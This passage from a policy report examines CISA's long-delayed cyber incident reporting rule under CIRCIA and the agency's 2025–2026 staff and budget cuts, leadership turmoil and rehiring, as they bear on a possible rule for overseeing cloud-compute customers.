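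Size also mattered. The chemical program eventually supervised about 3,200 sites at fixed addresses that inspectors could visit. The fertilizer program would have had to process every buyer in the country, many of whom bought only once a year. Overseeing the roughly 25 core cloud providers would be like running a much smaller chemical program. If CISA also had to register every reseller and check every foreign customer, the job would be more like the fertilizer program and might well end the same way.

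Commerce has done no better. Its customer-verification rule is stuck at the stage the fertilizer rule reached in 2011. If Congress wanted either agency to oversee cloud customers soon, it could allow that agency to issue an interim rule, limit the first stage to the largest providers, and leave out an expiry date like the one that let a single senator end the chemical program.

Even then, CISA would have to decide for itself whether a customer with a clean record and a plausible business was telling the truth, which it has never had to do. Its chemical inspectors assessed buildings, and when the agency checked people, it compared their names with a list that other officials had compiled.

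## The long-delayed rule on reporting cyber incidents

CIRCIA is a fairer test of whether CISA can finish a regulation than the fertilizer rule, which had already stalled when Congress created the agency in 2018. The law, which President Biden signed on March 15, 2022, requires CISA to write a rule that makes operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and then missed two targets of its own. On October 1, 2026, it sent a final version to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews major rules before publication.

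OIRA was still reviewing the rule on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and CISA does not appear to have published it since. So more than four and a half years after CIRCIA became law, no company has to report anything under it. The final text is not public, so the 2024 proposal is the best guide to what companies will have to do.

### Why Congress wanted the reports

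In its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), CISA counted more than three dozen existing federal requirements to report cyber incidents, on top of data-breach laws in all fifty states. But each regulator received reports only from its own industry, and nobody collected them from all sixteen critical infrastructure sectors.

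Several attacks had shown why that mattered. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds Orion, a program that companies and agencies use to manage their networks. In July 2021 criminals spread ransomware through Kaseya, whose software IT contractors use to look after their clients' computers. In each case one break-in led to many victims, and the government had to rely on those victims to come forward. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) also mentions the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which cut fuel supplies on the East Coast, and fears of Russian cyberattacks after the invasion of Ukraine, which began less than three weeks before Biden signed the law.

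### Who would have to report

The rule would cover any organization in the sixteen sectors that exceeds the Small Business Administration's small-business size limit for its industry. It would also cover some smaller organizations whose failure could do particular damage. Rural "critical access" hospitals would have to report because their patients may have nowhere else to go in an emergency. School districts with at least 1,000 students would also have to report. CISA considered a threshold of 2,500 students but chose the lower number because so many attacks hit districts with between 1,000 and 2,500.

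In information technology, even a small company would have to report if it knowingly sold hardware, software or services to the federal government, directly or through a reseller. CISA also included makers of industrial control equipment, developers of software with deep access to other systems, and companies that keep the internet's domain names working. The rule would apply to the whole company, so a cloud provider with federal customers would also have to report an attack on its commercial business, which FedRAMP's emergency instructions do not cover.

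CISA did not write a separate test for cloud providers, though it considered one for those that use open source software and asked for comments on the idea. It would rarely need one for providers that rent out compute on a large scale, because most would exceed the small-business limit for such companies, which is $40 million in annual revenue. At $2 an hour per chip, for example, ten thousand chips would bring in about $175 million a year. Almost any provider able to host a very large training run would therefore have to report its own breaches to CISA.

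CISA would not have a list of the providers covered by the rule, because companies would determine for themselves whether it applied to them and would not have to register. CISA would first hear from many of them when they reported an incident.

CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organizations, which would submit 210,525 reports by 2033. It estimated the total cost over the eleven years from 2023 at $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion. If reporting had started in early 2026, as the original timetable allowed, CISA would have received about 26,000 reports a year, or roughly 70 a day. By comparison, it issued 122 subpoenas about vulnerable devices in 2022.

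### What counts as a substantial incident

Companies would have to report only "substantial" incidents, and Congress left CISA to define them. Under the proposal, an incident is substantial if it causes any of the following:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems, such as a large theft of data or a long outage
- a serious effect on the safety and resilience of its operations, such as a greater risk that a water plant will release a hazardous chemical
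- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services
- unauthorized access to its systems or nonpublic information through a cloud provider, another outside host, an IT contractor or a compromised supplier

A company would have to report an incident only if it had caused harm. It would not have to report a phishing email that its filters blocked, or malware that its antivirus software caught before it could run. CISA also excluded security tests requested by a system's owner and police searches carried out with a warrant.

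Beyond that, companies would have to use their judgment. A website that went down for a few minutes would normally not count, but CISA pointed out that it might if the website was the company's main product, as with a webmail service. Whether a theft of data was substantial would depend on how much the thieves took and how sensitive it was. A hospital's lawyers could find that hard to settle in the short time allowed for reporting.

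A company would have 72 hours to report from the moment it "reasonably believes" that a substantial incident has occurred, even if it does not yet know the cause. If it paid a ransom, it would have 24 hours from the payment to report it, even if the attack was too minor to report. The company would describe the systems affected, the weaknesses the hackers exploited, their methods, and anything it knew about who they were. It would then send updates as it learned more, and keep its logs and other evidence for at least two years. A third party, such as a lawyer or a security consultant, could file for it.

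### When the breach comes through a cloud provider

The last kind of incident on the list has no minimum level of harm. If hackers broke into a cloud provider and used that access to enter a bank's cloud account, the bank would have to report the intrusion even if the hackers took nothing. Congress put the words "substantial" and "serious" before some kinds of harm but not this one, and CISA took the omission as deliberate. A compromised supplier may do little harm to each victim but a great deal to the country as a whole, and CISA can see the total only if all the victims report.

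The customer whose account the hackers entered would have to report the incident. The cloud provider would have to report only if the rule covered it and it had suffered a substantial incident itself, though CISA noted that an attack could hurt so many customers that it disrupted the provider's own business.

When Microsoft was hacked in 2023, it put off contacting CISA because it did not yet know the cause. The proposed rule would not have allowed that delay, since a company must report once it reasonably believes a substantial incident has occurred, and the use of a stolen signing key to open customers' mailboxes would almost certainly have been substantial. CISA would probably have had a report from Microsoft within days instead of having to contact the company first. Any victim that the rule covered would also have had to report. Federal agencies such as the State Department already report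 to CISA under another law.

But the hackers also rented a server from an American hosting company, which would have had nothing to report because nobody had broken into it. It had accepted a bad customer, the kind of problem a verification rule is meant to catch.

The same gap would apply to a company that rented ten thousand chips to train a model. CISA would hear about the company only if somebody attacked it. If the rule covered the company and hackers stole its model's weights, the company would have 72 hours to tell CISA. That would be useful, and considerably faster than Commerce's proposal, under which a provider would mention past thefts of weights only when it reported a training run. But CISA would still not learn from a CIRCIA report who owned the company, how much compute it had rented or what the model could do.

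CIRCIA leaves the Stored Communications Act in force, so a cloud provider may not use a report about its own incident to disclose customer records that the Act protects. If a power company reported that an attack had come from a server at a particular internet address, CISA would have the address and the provider's name, but it would need some other legal power to learn who had rented the server.

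### From a request to a courtroom

If CISA suspected that a company had hidden an incident, perhaps because a ransomware gang had boasted about it online, CIRCIA would let the agency's director send the company a request for information. If the company did not reply within 72 hours, or replied inadequately, the director could issue a subpoena, but could not delegate that decision. The proposal includes a procedure for companies to appeal against a subpoena.

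If a company ignored the subpoena, CISA could not sue, so it would refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal district court to enforce the subpoena. A company that defied the court could be held in contempt. CISA could also start the process of suspending or barring a company from federal contracts, a bigger threat to a large cloud provider than to most companies. Anyone who knowingly lied in a report would face prosecution under the federal law on false statements, which carries up to five years in prison. State and local governments would also have to report, but Congress exempted them from the subpoenas and lawsuits.

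There is no fine for failing to report, and a company that CISA caught could avoid court by answering the agency's request for information. CISA must also consider how hard it was for the company to tell that an incident had occurred. This is lenient, but Congress was dealing with victims of crime, and a large fine on top of a ransom would have looked cruel.

Such a sequence would probably be too gentle for overseeing cloud customers, and Commerce's proposal relies on heavy fines instead. Under a rule modeled on CIRCIA, a provider could hide a large rental, keep the customer, and hand over the details when a subpoena arrived months later. By then the customer might have finished training its model.

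CISA would also need a reason to ask for information. Cyberattacks often leave traces that outsiders can see, such as a hospital turning away ambulances or stolen files for sale on a criminal website. A company that rents many chips leaves few such traces. The proposal gives CISA no routine power to inspect a company's records for unreported incidents, while Commerce's proposal allowed for audits. Without a similar power, a verification rule would rely on all providers to be honest, including those least likely to be.

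### What the government could do with a report

Congress protected companies that report incidents, much as it had in the 2015 sharing law. Reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Nobody can sue a company for submitting one, and opponents in a lawsuit cannot use the report as evidence. Federal, state and local regulators may not punish a company based on information they obtained solely from its report to CISA. If a power company's report showed that it had ignored a security rule, its regulator would need evidence from another source to punish it.

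Regulators may still use reports when they write new rules on information systems. The ban on enforcement also does not apply if a regulator expressly lets companies meet its own reporting requirement by reporting to CISA. Police and prosecutors may use reports to pursue the hackers, and CISA listed that as a benefit of the rule.

The protection does not cover information that CISA has to obtain by subpoena. If a company's answers to a subpoena suggested that it had broken the law, the director could pass them to the Attorney General or the company's regulator, who could use them against it. So a company that reports promptly, or at least answers the first request, is much safer than one that waits. This is a clever substitute for a fine, because it gives a company with something to hide a reason to come forward early and lets CISA keep its reputation as the agency that helps.

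Some of this could carry over to cloud customers. A law could protect a provider that reported a suspicious renter and withhold that protection from one that waited for a subpoena. The renter could not have the same protection, because the report would be meant to let the government act against it. Banks already work under similar rules. When an American bank files a suspicious activity report with the Treasury, the law shields it from lawsuits over the report and forbids it to tell the customer. CIRCIA contains no such ban, since the company filing the report and the company it concerns are normally the same.

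### The objections, and the case for speed

Many commenters wanted a narrower rule, a lighter burden, clearer terms and a better fit with other federal requirements, according to CISA's regulatory agenda, as reported by MeriTalk. The cost to a typical company looks modest. Industry's $1.4 billion would average about $4,400 per organization over eleven years, and CISA expected the largest part to be the cost of reading and understanding the rule. Most organizations would never file a report, but those that did would be filing during an attack, when the people who understood the problem were busy trying to stop it.

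The rule's breadth is a problem for CISA as well. If hackers compromised a popular software supplier, thousands of its customers might send in nearly identical reports about intrusions that had done them no harm. CISA wants these reports because their number would show how far the attack had spread, but someone would have to read them while the attack was still going on. It is reasonable to worry that CISA couldn't keep up, since its threat-sharing feed struggled with a simpler task.

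The complaint about overlap is probably the strongest. *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, objected that the proposal greatly widened federal reporting without harmonizing it with existing duties. A large bank that hackers shut down must already notify its federal regulator within 36 hours. If it is publicly traded, it must also tell investors within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. CIRCIA would add a third report to a third office, with a different deadline and definition of what to report.

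CISA did offer to let a company skip the CIRCIA report if it had already given substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time, provided that agency had signed an agreement with CISA. But CISA cannot make other agencies sign, and CIRCIA does not let it override their rules. Congress had anticipated the problem and created a council, chaired by the Secretary of Homeland Security, to coordinate the requirements. DHS reported on the council's work in September 2023, and CISA drew on its model definition of a reportable incident, but the three dozen requirements remained. According to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to those requirements, but nobody outside the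 government can check that yet.

But there is a good argument for making companies report quickly. Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* imagines a water utility operator who notices a control system communicating with the outside world when it shouldn't be, which could be a wrong setting or the start of an attack. If the utility reports at once, CISA can warn the next utility on the hackers' list. If it waits several weeks for a full investigation, the warning will come too late. That is why CISA wants companies to report once they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and make corrections later. It argued that delay would greatly undermine the purpose of the law.

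A three-day deadline seems a fair compromise because it gives a company time to confirm that something is wrong and is still quick enough to help others. How much it helps depends on whether CISA can spot patterns among some 70 reports a day and send out warnings before the information is stale. Nobody can judge that until the reports start to arrive.

Reports on large renters of compute are less urgent. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so an overseer that received a report within Commerce's 15 days could usually still act. The exception is a customer who is using rented machines to attack somebody, but then the victim's CIRCIA report might well reach the government before any report from the provider.

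### Who caused the delay

Congress gave CISA two years to publish a proposal and another 18 months to finish the rule, so companies could not have expected a final text before the autumn of 2025. The table shows how each step then slipped.

| Step | Due | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | March 15, 2024 | Published April 4, 2024 | CISA was about three weeks late |
| Final rule, legal deadline | Early October 2025 | Missed | The government had already moved the date to May 2026 |
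| Final rule, first target | May 2026 | Missed | CISA chose to hold town halls, and a funding lapse then postponed them |
| Final rule, second target | September 2026 | Sent to OIRA on October 1 | CISA finished too late to allow for the review |
| White House review | December 30, 2026, under the usual 90-day limit | Pending on November 11 | OIRA has not finished |

CISA had already postponed the final rule when the government shut down at the start of October 2025, days before the legal deadline. A regulatory agenda that appeared briefly on OIRA's website on August 15 gave a new date of May 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported. The official version, released on September 4, gave the same date, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure*.

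Outsiders cannot tell who wanted those extra months. OIRA compiles the agenda from dates agencies send in, so CISA may have asked for more time, or the new administration may have wanted to review a rule from Biden's term. Both explanations seem plausible, since CISA was losing a large part of its staff in 2025 and a rule costing $2.6 billion fit poorly with Trump's order on cutting regulation.

The public had three months to comment on the proposal, because CISA extended the original two-month period to July 3, 2024. In early 2026, CISA chose to schedule town halls for March 9 to April 2. It called them a "limited additional opportunity" for comments on the rule's scope and burden, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Then DHS's funding lapsed and CISA had to call the meetings off. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned at the time, in *CISA Seeks Additional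 Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026), that this would probably delay the final rule.

It probably did, by about three months, since CISA held the meetings in June. But May was never a realistic date, because even on the original schedule CISA would have had less than two months after the last meeting to consider what it had heard, rewrite the rule and get it through a White House review that can take 90 days. In July, Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported the new September target, which CISA also missed.

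The final rule was a little over 13 months late by November 11. The DHS lapse accounts for about three of those months. The 2025 shutdown lasted six weeks, though it is unclear how much work on the rule it interrupted, and by that date OIRA had held the rule for another six weeks. That leaves about seven months that CISA and the administration can't blame on Congress or the review. These figures are rough because some work must have continued during the lapses.

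CISA did benefit from the delay. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), three lawyers who followed the June meetings, thought they offered clues to how the agency might settle the main disputes (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). A narrower rule might attract fewer lawsuits and fewer pointless reports, but CISA may also have spent two years collecting the same complaints twice. Mondaq's *Last Call For Public Comment On DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* says it remains unclear how extensively the agency changed the proposal, and advised companies with objections to take them to the White House while they still could. It added that the White House has often cleared such rules within a few weeks, so this review, which had already lasted nearly six weeks, was not especially quick.

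A major rule normally takes effect at least 60 days after publication, and the CIRCIA rule is expected to apply from early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

Meanwhile, on November 9, CISA introduced a more detailed form that companies can use to report incidents voluntarily. The form asks whether an attack involved malware, trickery or an insider. It uses the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of hackers' methods, so that analysts can match reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* noted that CISA did not say whether companies would use the same form under CIRCIA.

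### What this implies for a rule on cloud customers

If the rule takes effect in early 2027, CISA will have taken nearly five years to implement the law. At that pace, a customer-verification law passed in early 2027 would not bind cloud providers until around the start of 2032, when any compute threshold Congress set in 2027 would be long out of date.

CISA may do better with cloud providers than it has with CIRCIA. CIRCIA covers about 316,000 organizations, from rural hospitals to nuclear plants, and CISA had to devise criteria sector by sector. Commerce's cloud rule would affect far fewer companies, all in one industry. Much of the dispute over CIRCIA is about its overlap with dozens of older requirements, but no final federal rule yet requires cloud providers to verify their customers. A threshold based on the number of operations or chips is also easier to define than a "substantial"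 incident.

But CISA also had advantages with CIRCIA that it might not have again. Congress gave it a clear instruction, a deadline and protections that companies wanted. The reporting companies were victims, and few of them objected to the idea of the government warning others. Cloud providers would be reporting on their own customers, and the industry's advisers have already told the White House that verification was unlikely to work. Under pressure over CIRCIA, CISA extended the comment period and later reopened the discussion, and cloud companies could press it at least as hard.

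The delay probably has more to do with the form of the law than with the agency. After the Colonial Pipeline attack in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), another part of DHS, took about three weeks to order the most important pipeline companies to report cyber incidents to CISA. It already had the power to issue emergency security directives without first asking for comments. Later that year it extended similar duties to airports and airlines. BIS also moved faster this autumn with its rule on remote access to chips, because export rules are exempt from most of the usual procedures. CISA has no comparable power over private companies, so it had to follow the slower, usual procedures.

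For cloud customers, Congress could put the first threshold and the list of required facts in the law itself, so that the largest providers had to start reporting on a fixed date whether or not CISA had finished its rule. CISA would then write regulations only to adjust the threshold and settle the details. Under CIRCIA, by contrast, Congress made every company's duty to report wait for the final rule, so any delay in the rule, whoever caused it, also delayed the reports.

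Finishing the CIRCIA rule would still help CISA's case. The agency would have a working system for receiving confidential reports, lawyers who had drafted and defended a major regulation, and some experience of making reluctant companies respond. Cloud providers above the size limit would already be using that system to report their own breaches. Adding a second kind of report would be much cheaper than building a new office for it, if CISA had enough people to read both.

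## Staff and budget cuts in 2025 and the rehiring of 2026

CISA employed more than 3,000 people when it proposed the CIRCIA rule in April 2024, and 2,285 at the end of March 2026. The Trump administration had set out to shrink the agency, but by the summer of 2026 the agency was trying to hire several hundred people. A new office to oversee cloud customers would have to compete for those recruits with teams that are already short of staff.

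### How many people work at CISA

Reports about CISA's size often disagree because some count funded positions, some count full-time equivalents (FTEs), and others count employees. A funded position is a job that the budget pays for, whether or not anyone holds it. An FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so a full-time employee who leaves halfway through the year counts as half.

The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) distinguishes the three and is the source of most figures below. The January 2026 count comes from MeriTalk, and the approximate figures come from Nextgov/FCW's *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce cuts* (2026).

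| | People employed | Funded positions | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 3,395 | 3,732 | 3,294 |
| Before the cuts, early 2025 | about 3,300 | 3,732 | 3,294 |
| September 2025 | 3,178 | 3,732 | 3,294 |
| January 2026 | 2,389 | – | – |
| End of March 2026 | 2,285 | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | about 2,200 | – | – |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | – | 2,865 | 2,528 |

The 3,300 figure may be a rounded headcount, or reporters may have taken it from the FTE column, where the number is almost the same. Either way, CISA had lost about a third of its staff by spring 2026.

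The September 2025 count looks too high, since press reports had put the losses at about 1,000 by that June. The likely reason is the government's deferred resignation program, which let employees stop working but kept paying them until the fiscal year ended on September 30 (Defense One, *2026 budget proposal would axe one-third of CISA workforce*, 2025). Hundreds of people who had already stopped working were probably still on the payroll that day.

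### How people left

The administration dismissed some employees outright. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that they included recent recruits still on probation, some of whom worked on the red teams that simulate attacks on a network to find its weak points. Most of the others left under pressure. In April 2025, *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported a plan to remove about 1,300 people, including 40 percent of the agency's contractors. DHS was meanwhile offering early retirement, or a payment of up to $25,000, to employees who left voluntarily.

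About 600 people accepted the second buyout offer, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, which drew on Axios's reporting. The departures were officially voluntary, but a former senior official told Axios, "I don't know anyone who wanted to leave." Buyouts also give an agency little control over whom it loses, because the people with the best offers elsewhere can leave most easily. By the end of May 2025, nearly all of CISA's senior leaders had resigned or said they would (Forno, 2025, *Federal shutdown deals blow to already hobbled cybersecurity agency*).

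CISA lost fewer people to reassignment. Its former acting director told Congress in February 2026 that DHS had moved about 70 of its employees to other DHS offices and just over 30 people into CISA. Some of those who left reportedly went to immigration enforcement. Representative Eric Swalwell, then the senior Democrat on the House cybersecurity subcommittee, demanded that CISA take back the people it had transferred or dismissed, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

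CISA then went through two shutdowns. Only about a third of its employees stayed at work during the first, which began on October 1, 2025. DHS's own funding lapsed again from February 14 to April 30, 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. More employees quit during those 76 days, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees*. In total, CISA spent more than half of the seven months from October to April without normal funding. If a provider had sent a report on a large training run early in either shutdown, it could have gone unread for weeks.

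In a memo of November 5, 2025, CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, told staff that the cuts had limited the agency's ability to support national security. He described an "approximately 40% vacancy rate across key mission areas", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Which units shrank

The Stakeholder Engagement Division, which runs many of CISA's voluntary partnerships, was an early target for cuts. The White House's fiscal 2027 request would remove 120 of the division's 145 positions and more than $50 million. Much of this had already happened. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) reports that the administration was proposing to close offices CISA had already shut, including those for council management and international affairs.

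CISA justified the request by saying it would concentrate on its duties as a sector lead and as national coordinator. But those duties involve extensive contact with companies, and with the new ANCHOR-CI councils, someone at the agency has to do the kind of work the council managers used to do.

The National Risk Management Center studies threats that could spread across several kinds of infrastructure, so it would be a natural place to examine what might happen if a hostile developer trained a powerful model on American chips. The White House's fiscal 2026 request would have cut 35 positions and $70 million from the center, and in 2025 officials were considering moving some of its work to the Cybersecurity Division. The center's actual losses may have differed from those proposed.

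Infrastructure security was the exception in the 2026 request, which would have increased funding for it. But according to Cybersecurity Dive, the 2027 request would end CISA's work on chemical security, where staff had already fallen by three-quarters, and reduce the number of its security advisers around the country.

### What the White House asked for and what Congress gave

| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
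|---|---|---|---|
| White House request | – | 2,378 | 2,487 |
| Enacted by Congress | 2,873 | 2,605 | no full-year budget yet |

For fiscal 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut $495 million and 1,083 positions from CISA. Congress cut $268 million. In January, negotiators from both houses agreed to give CISA money to fill "critical" positions, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026), but a dispute over immigration enforcement held up DHS's budget until the end of April.

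CISA's budget fell by 9 percent between 2025 and 2026, while its staff fell by about a third. The administration brought about the staff losses, largely through buyouts and dismissals, before Congress had settled the budget. Congress did not order losses on that scale. An appropriation for an oversight office would therefore pay for staff but not guarantee that they stay. Congress could write a minimum number of employees into the law, though that would be unusual, and an administration determined to shrink the office might find ways around it.

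For fiscal 2027, the White House requested $118 million less for CISA than Congress enacted for 2026. The widely quoted cut of $386 million is the difference from 2025. The White House published its request on April 3, 27 days before Congress finished the 2026 budget. The request is $109 million higher than the one the White House made a year earlier.

The White House's summary put the cut at $707 million, while CyberScoop found a figure of $361 million in another budget document. According to AFCEA, an association of military and government communications specialists, the request would reduce CISA's main operating account from $2.38 billion to $2.02 billion, which almost certainly accounts for the $361 million. It would also cut $69 million from procurement and add $43 million for research, mostly for work that CISA would inherit from another DHS office. Together, these changes make a net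 cut of $387 million, which matches the $386 million apart from rounding.

The White House probably reached $707 million by adding up the programs it wanted to cut and leaving out increases elsewhere, such as pay and the work transferred from the other office. AFCEA described the smaller cut as the net figure after adjustments and transfers, which fits this explanation. CyberScoop thought the White House might have used a different starting point, since the summary compared the request with a full year of stopgap funding. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the starting point would have to be about $3.2 billion, well above the $2.87 billion CISA received in 2025. DHS and CISA did not immediately answer CyberScoop's request for clarification. The better number for judging what CISA could afford is $386 million, or $118 million compared with its current budget.

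The proposed staff cut is also smaller in practice than it sounds. Removing 867 positions would leave 2,865, but CISA employed only 2,285 people in March, so the White House was asking for money to employ 580 more people than CISA had. The cut would still stop CISA from later returning to its 2024 size.

House appropriators have proposed giving CISA about $400 million more than the White House requested, including $31 million for critical hires. That would put its budget slightly above the 2025 level. As of August, the full House had not voted on the bill and the Senate had not published its own version.

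### The administration's reasons and the replies

The administration says it wants CISA to return to its core mission of defending federal networks and critical infrastructure, and it accuses the agency of political bias. The White House budget office's 2027 proposal claimed that CISA had been "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems", according to SecurityWeek's *White House Seeks to Slash CISA Funding by $707 Million*. The complaint goes back to 2020, when Trump fired the agency's first director, Chris Krebs, for rejecting his claim that the election had been stolen. Republicans also objected to CISA's work with social media companies on misinformation about elections and COVID-19.

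Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, replied that CISA was spending $2 million on countering information operations as of 2023, and that congressional Republicans had asked for the work. CISA had said that it ended the work before Trump returned to office. If Thompson's figure is right, the work took less than a tenth of one percent of the budget, so ending it can't explain the loss of a third of the staff. The censorship complaint also has no obvious connection to chemical security.

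Even before the cuts, some experts doubted that CISA was effective at protecting infrastructure, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. An agency with limited money might reasonably do fewer things well, and Nick Andersen, the acting director, has called for "ruthless prioritization". But buyouts are a poor way to prioritize, since employees decide who leaves. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told Axios that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to advise on AI-driven hacking.

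At a Senate hearing on November 19, Senator Elissa Slotkin said the 2027 budget request would cut the program through which CISA had identified a threat to water systems in July and briefed states, including her own state of Michigan. Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee to run the agency, did not promise to keep the program. "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. He offered to come back and ask for more money if he found gaps.

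### Almost two years without a confirmed director

The Senate has not confirmed a director since Jen Easterly left in January 2025. In March 2025, Trump nominated Sean Plankey, then an adviser at the Coast Guard. Senator Ron Wyden put a hold on the nomination, which prevents a quick vote, until CISA published a report on security flaws in American telephone networks. Senator Rick Scott of Florida reportedly blocked it too, after DHS canceled a Coast Guard contract with a shipyard in his state. Neither dispute seems to have been about Plankey's qualifications. The White House withdrew the nomination on April 27, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA*.

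Gottumukkala led the agency for much of this time. At a House hearing in January 2026, Democrats asked him about a reported failed polygraph and about attempts to reassign CISA's chief information officer, according to Government Executive's *Democrats press CISA’s acting chief over major staffing cuts* (2026). In a letter to two inspectors general that March, Rep. James Walkinshaw's office (2026) stated that Gottumukkala had failed two polygraph tests, which he needed to pass before another agency would share especially sensitive intelligence with CISA. The letter also stated that DHS had suspended the security clearances of at least five career employees and a contractor who had helped arrange the tests. If this account is right, it matters for customer oversight, because intelligence of this kind may be the government's only way to know that a company is a front for a foreign developer.

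Andersen replaced Gottumukkala in February 2026. By November he was nearing the legal time limit for acting officials, though a new nomination could pause the clock, as CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA* explains. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for a regulator than for an advisory agency, because courts may overturn a regulator's orders if the official who issued them was not lawfully in office. In 2020 a federal judge threw out new restrictions on an immigration program because Chad Wolf, who had issued them, was not lawfully serving as acting Secretary of Homeland Security. A cloud provider facing a large fine would check whether the official who signed the order had the authority to do so.

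Trump nominated LoSapio on November 9. LoSapio has been chief information security officer at Palantir, a data analysis company with large government contracts, since 2024. At his hearing, a senator asked whether the events of January 6, 2021, were an attack on the Capitol, and he answered, "No, sir." *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to place holds on his nomination. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so his chances will probably get worse if the holds last into the new year.

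### Leaked credentials

CISA has also had trouble protecting its own credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to an agency's systems. A contractor leaked CISA credentials on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The intruder in the 2024 break-in at the chemical program had to exploit a software flaw, but someone who finds a working credential can simply log in, and the system may not detect anything unusual. The harm from a leak depends on what the credentials give access to and how soon the agency cancels them.

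The leak also shows a limit of the staffing figures, which leave out contractors. An agency that loses a third of its employees may rely more on contractors, and each one with access to a register of compute customers would be another person who could expose it. Other parts of DHS have also had breaches. In July 2026 the department investigated one in a network it uses to exchange sensitive information with police forces, and in October activists claimed to have published a database identifying more than 41,000 DHS employees, according to Evans (2026), in *Trump Picks Palantir’s Security Chief To Run CISA*.

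### Hiring again

The reversal began in November 2025, when Gottumukkala told staff in a memo that CISA had to hire again during fiscal 2026. By June 2026 Andersen planned to recruit 329 "mission-critical" employees and expected to make about 180 tentative job offers by the end of the month, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026).

The Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, went further that month, telling a House subcommittee that he wanted about 600 recruits but did not intend to restore every lost position, according to MeriTalk's *Mullin*. He thought hiring would take about 12 months, or longer, once the Senate had confirmed a director. His plan fits closely with the proposal to cut 867 positions, although news reports contrasted the two. If CISA hired 600 people and nobody else left, it would have about 2,885 employees, almost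 exactly the number of positions in the 2027 request.

Recruits have been slow to arrive. In September about 250 were still waiting for security clearances, and some may take other offers instead. Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, also doubts that people will want to join CISA after watching officials push out its staff and publicly criticize their work.

On November 25 the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people in mission-critical roles and expected to hire more than 400 others in the coming months. The usual hiring limits no longer applied to the agency. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* noted that the White House did not say how many people CISA now employs. Less than a week earlier, senators had heard that CISA still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. That suggests it had a little over 2,300, so some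 of the new recruits must have replaced people who were still leaving.

Congress may eventually get a better count. On August 20 five House Democrats asked GAO to examine the cuts, in a letter published by Rep. James Walkinshaw's office (2026). They wanted to know:

- how the size, location and makeup of CISA's workforce, including contractors, had changed over five years
- which programs had suffered, and what CISA and infrastructure companies said about the effects
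- what data CISA uses to plan its workforce
- whether its hiring strategy fits its present and future duties

GAO confirmed receiving the request but had not yet decided whether to do the work. In September, House Democrats also introduced a bill that would require an assessment of CISA's staffing needs.

### Would the new staff suit an oversight office?

CISA would probably find it harder to hire the right people than to hire enough of them. If the regime covered only the 25 or so core cloud providers, an office of 50 might be enough to start with, which is one in twelve of the 600 recruits Mullin wants.

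CISA's chemical security staff had the most relevant experience, but most of them no longer do that work. The agency still has staff who understand how hackers abuse cloud services, though the dismissals affected its red teams and the 2025 plans included cuts to the team that hunts for intruders. As of October, it also still had the officials who finished the CIRCIA rule. They may be the most valuable group for a new regime, but they will be busy once the CIRCIA reports start to arrive.

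CISA's contacts with industry have suffered more. An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder to know who at CISA should receive threat information. The source also thought that employees no longer seemed free to work with companies as they once had. To oversee cloud customers, CISA would need those contacts to learn how customers disguise themselves, and new staff would take time to rebuild the relationships.

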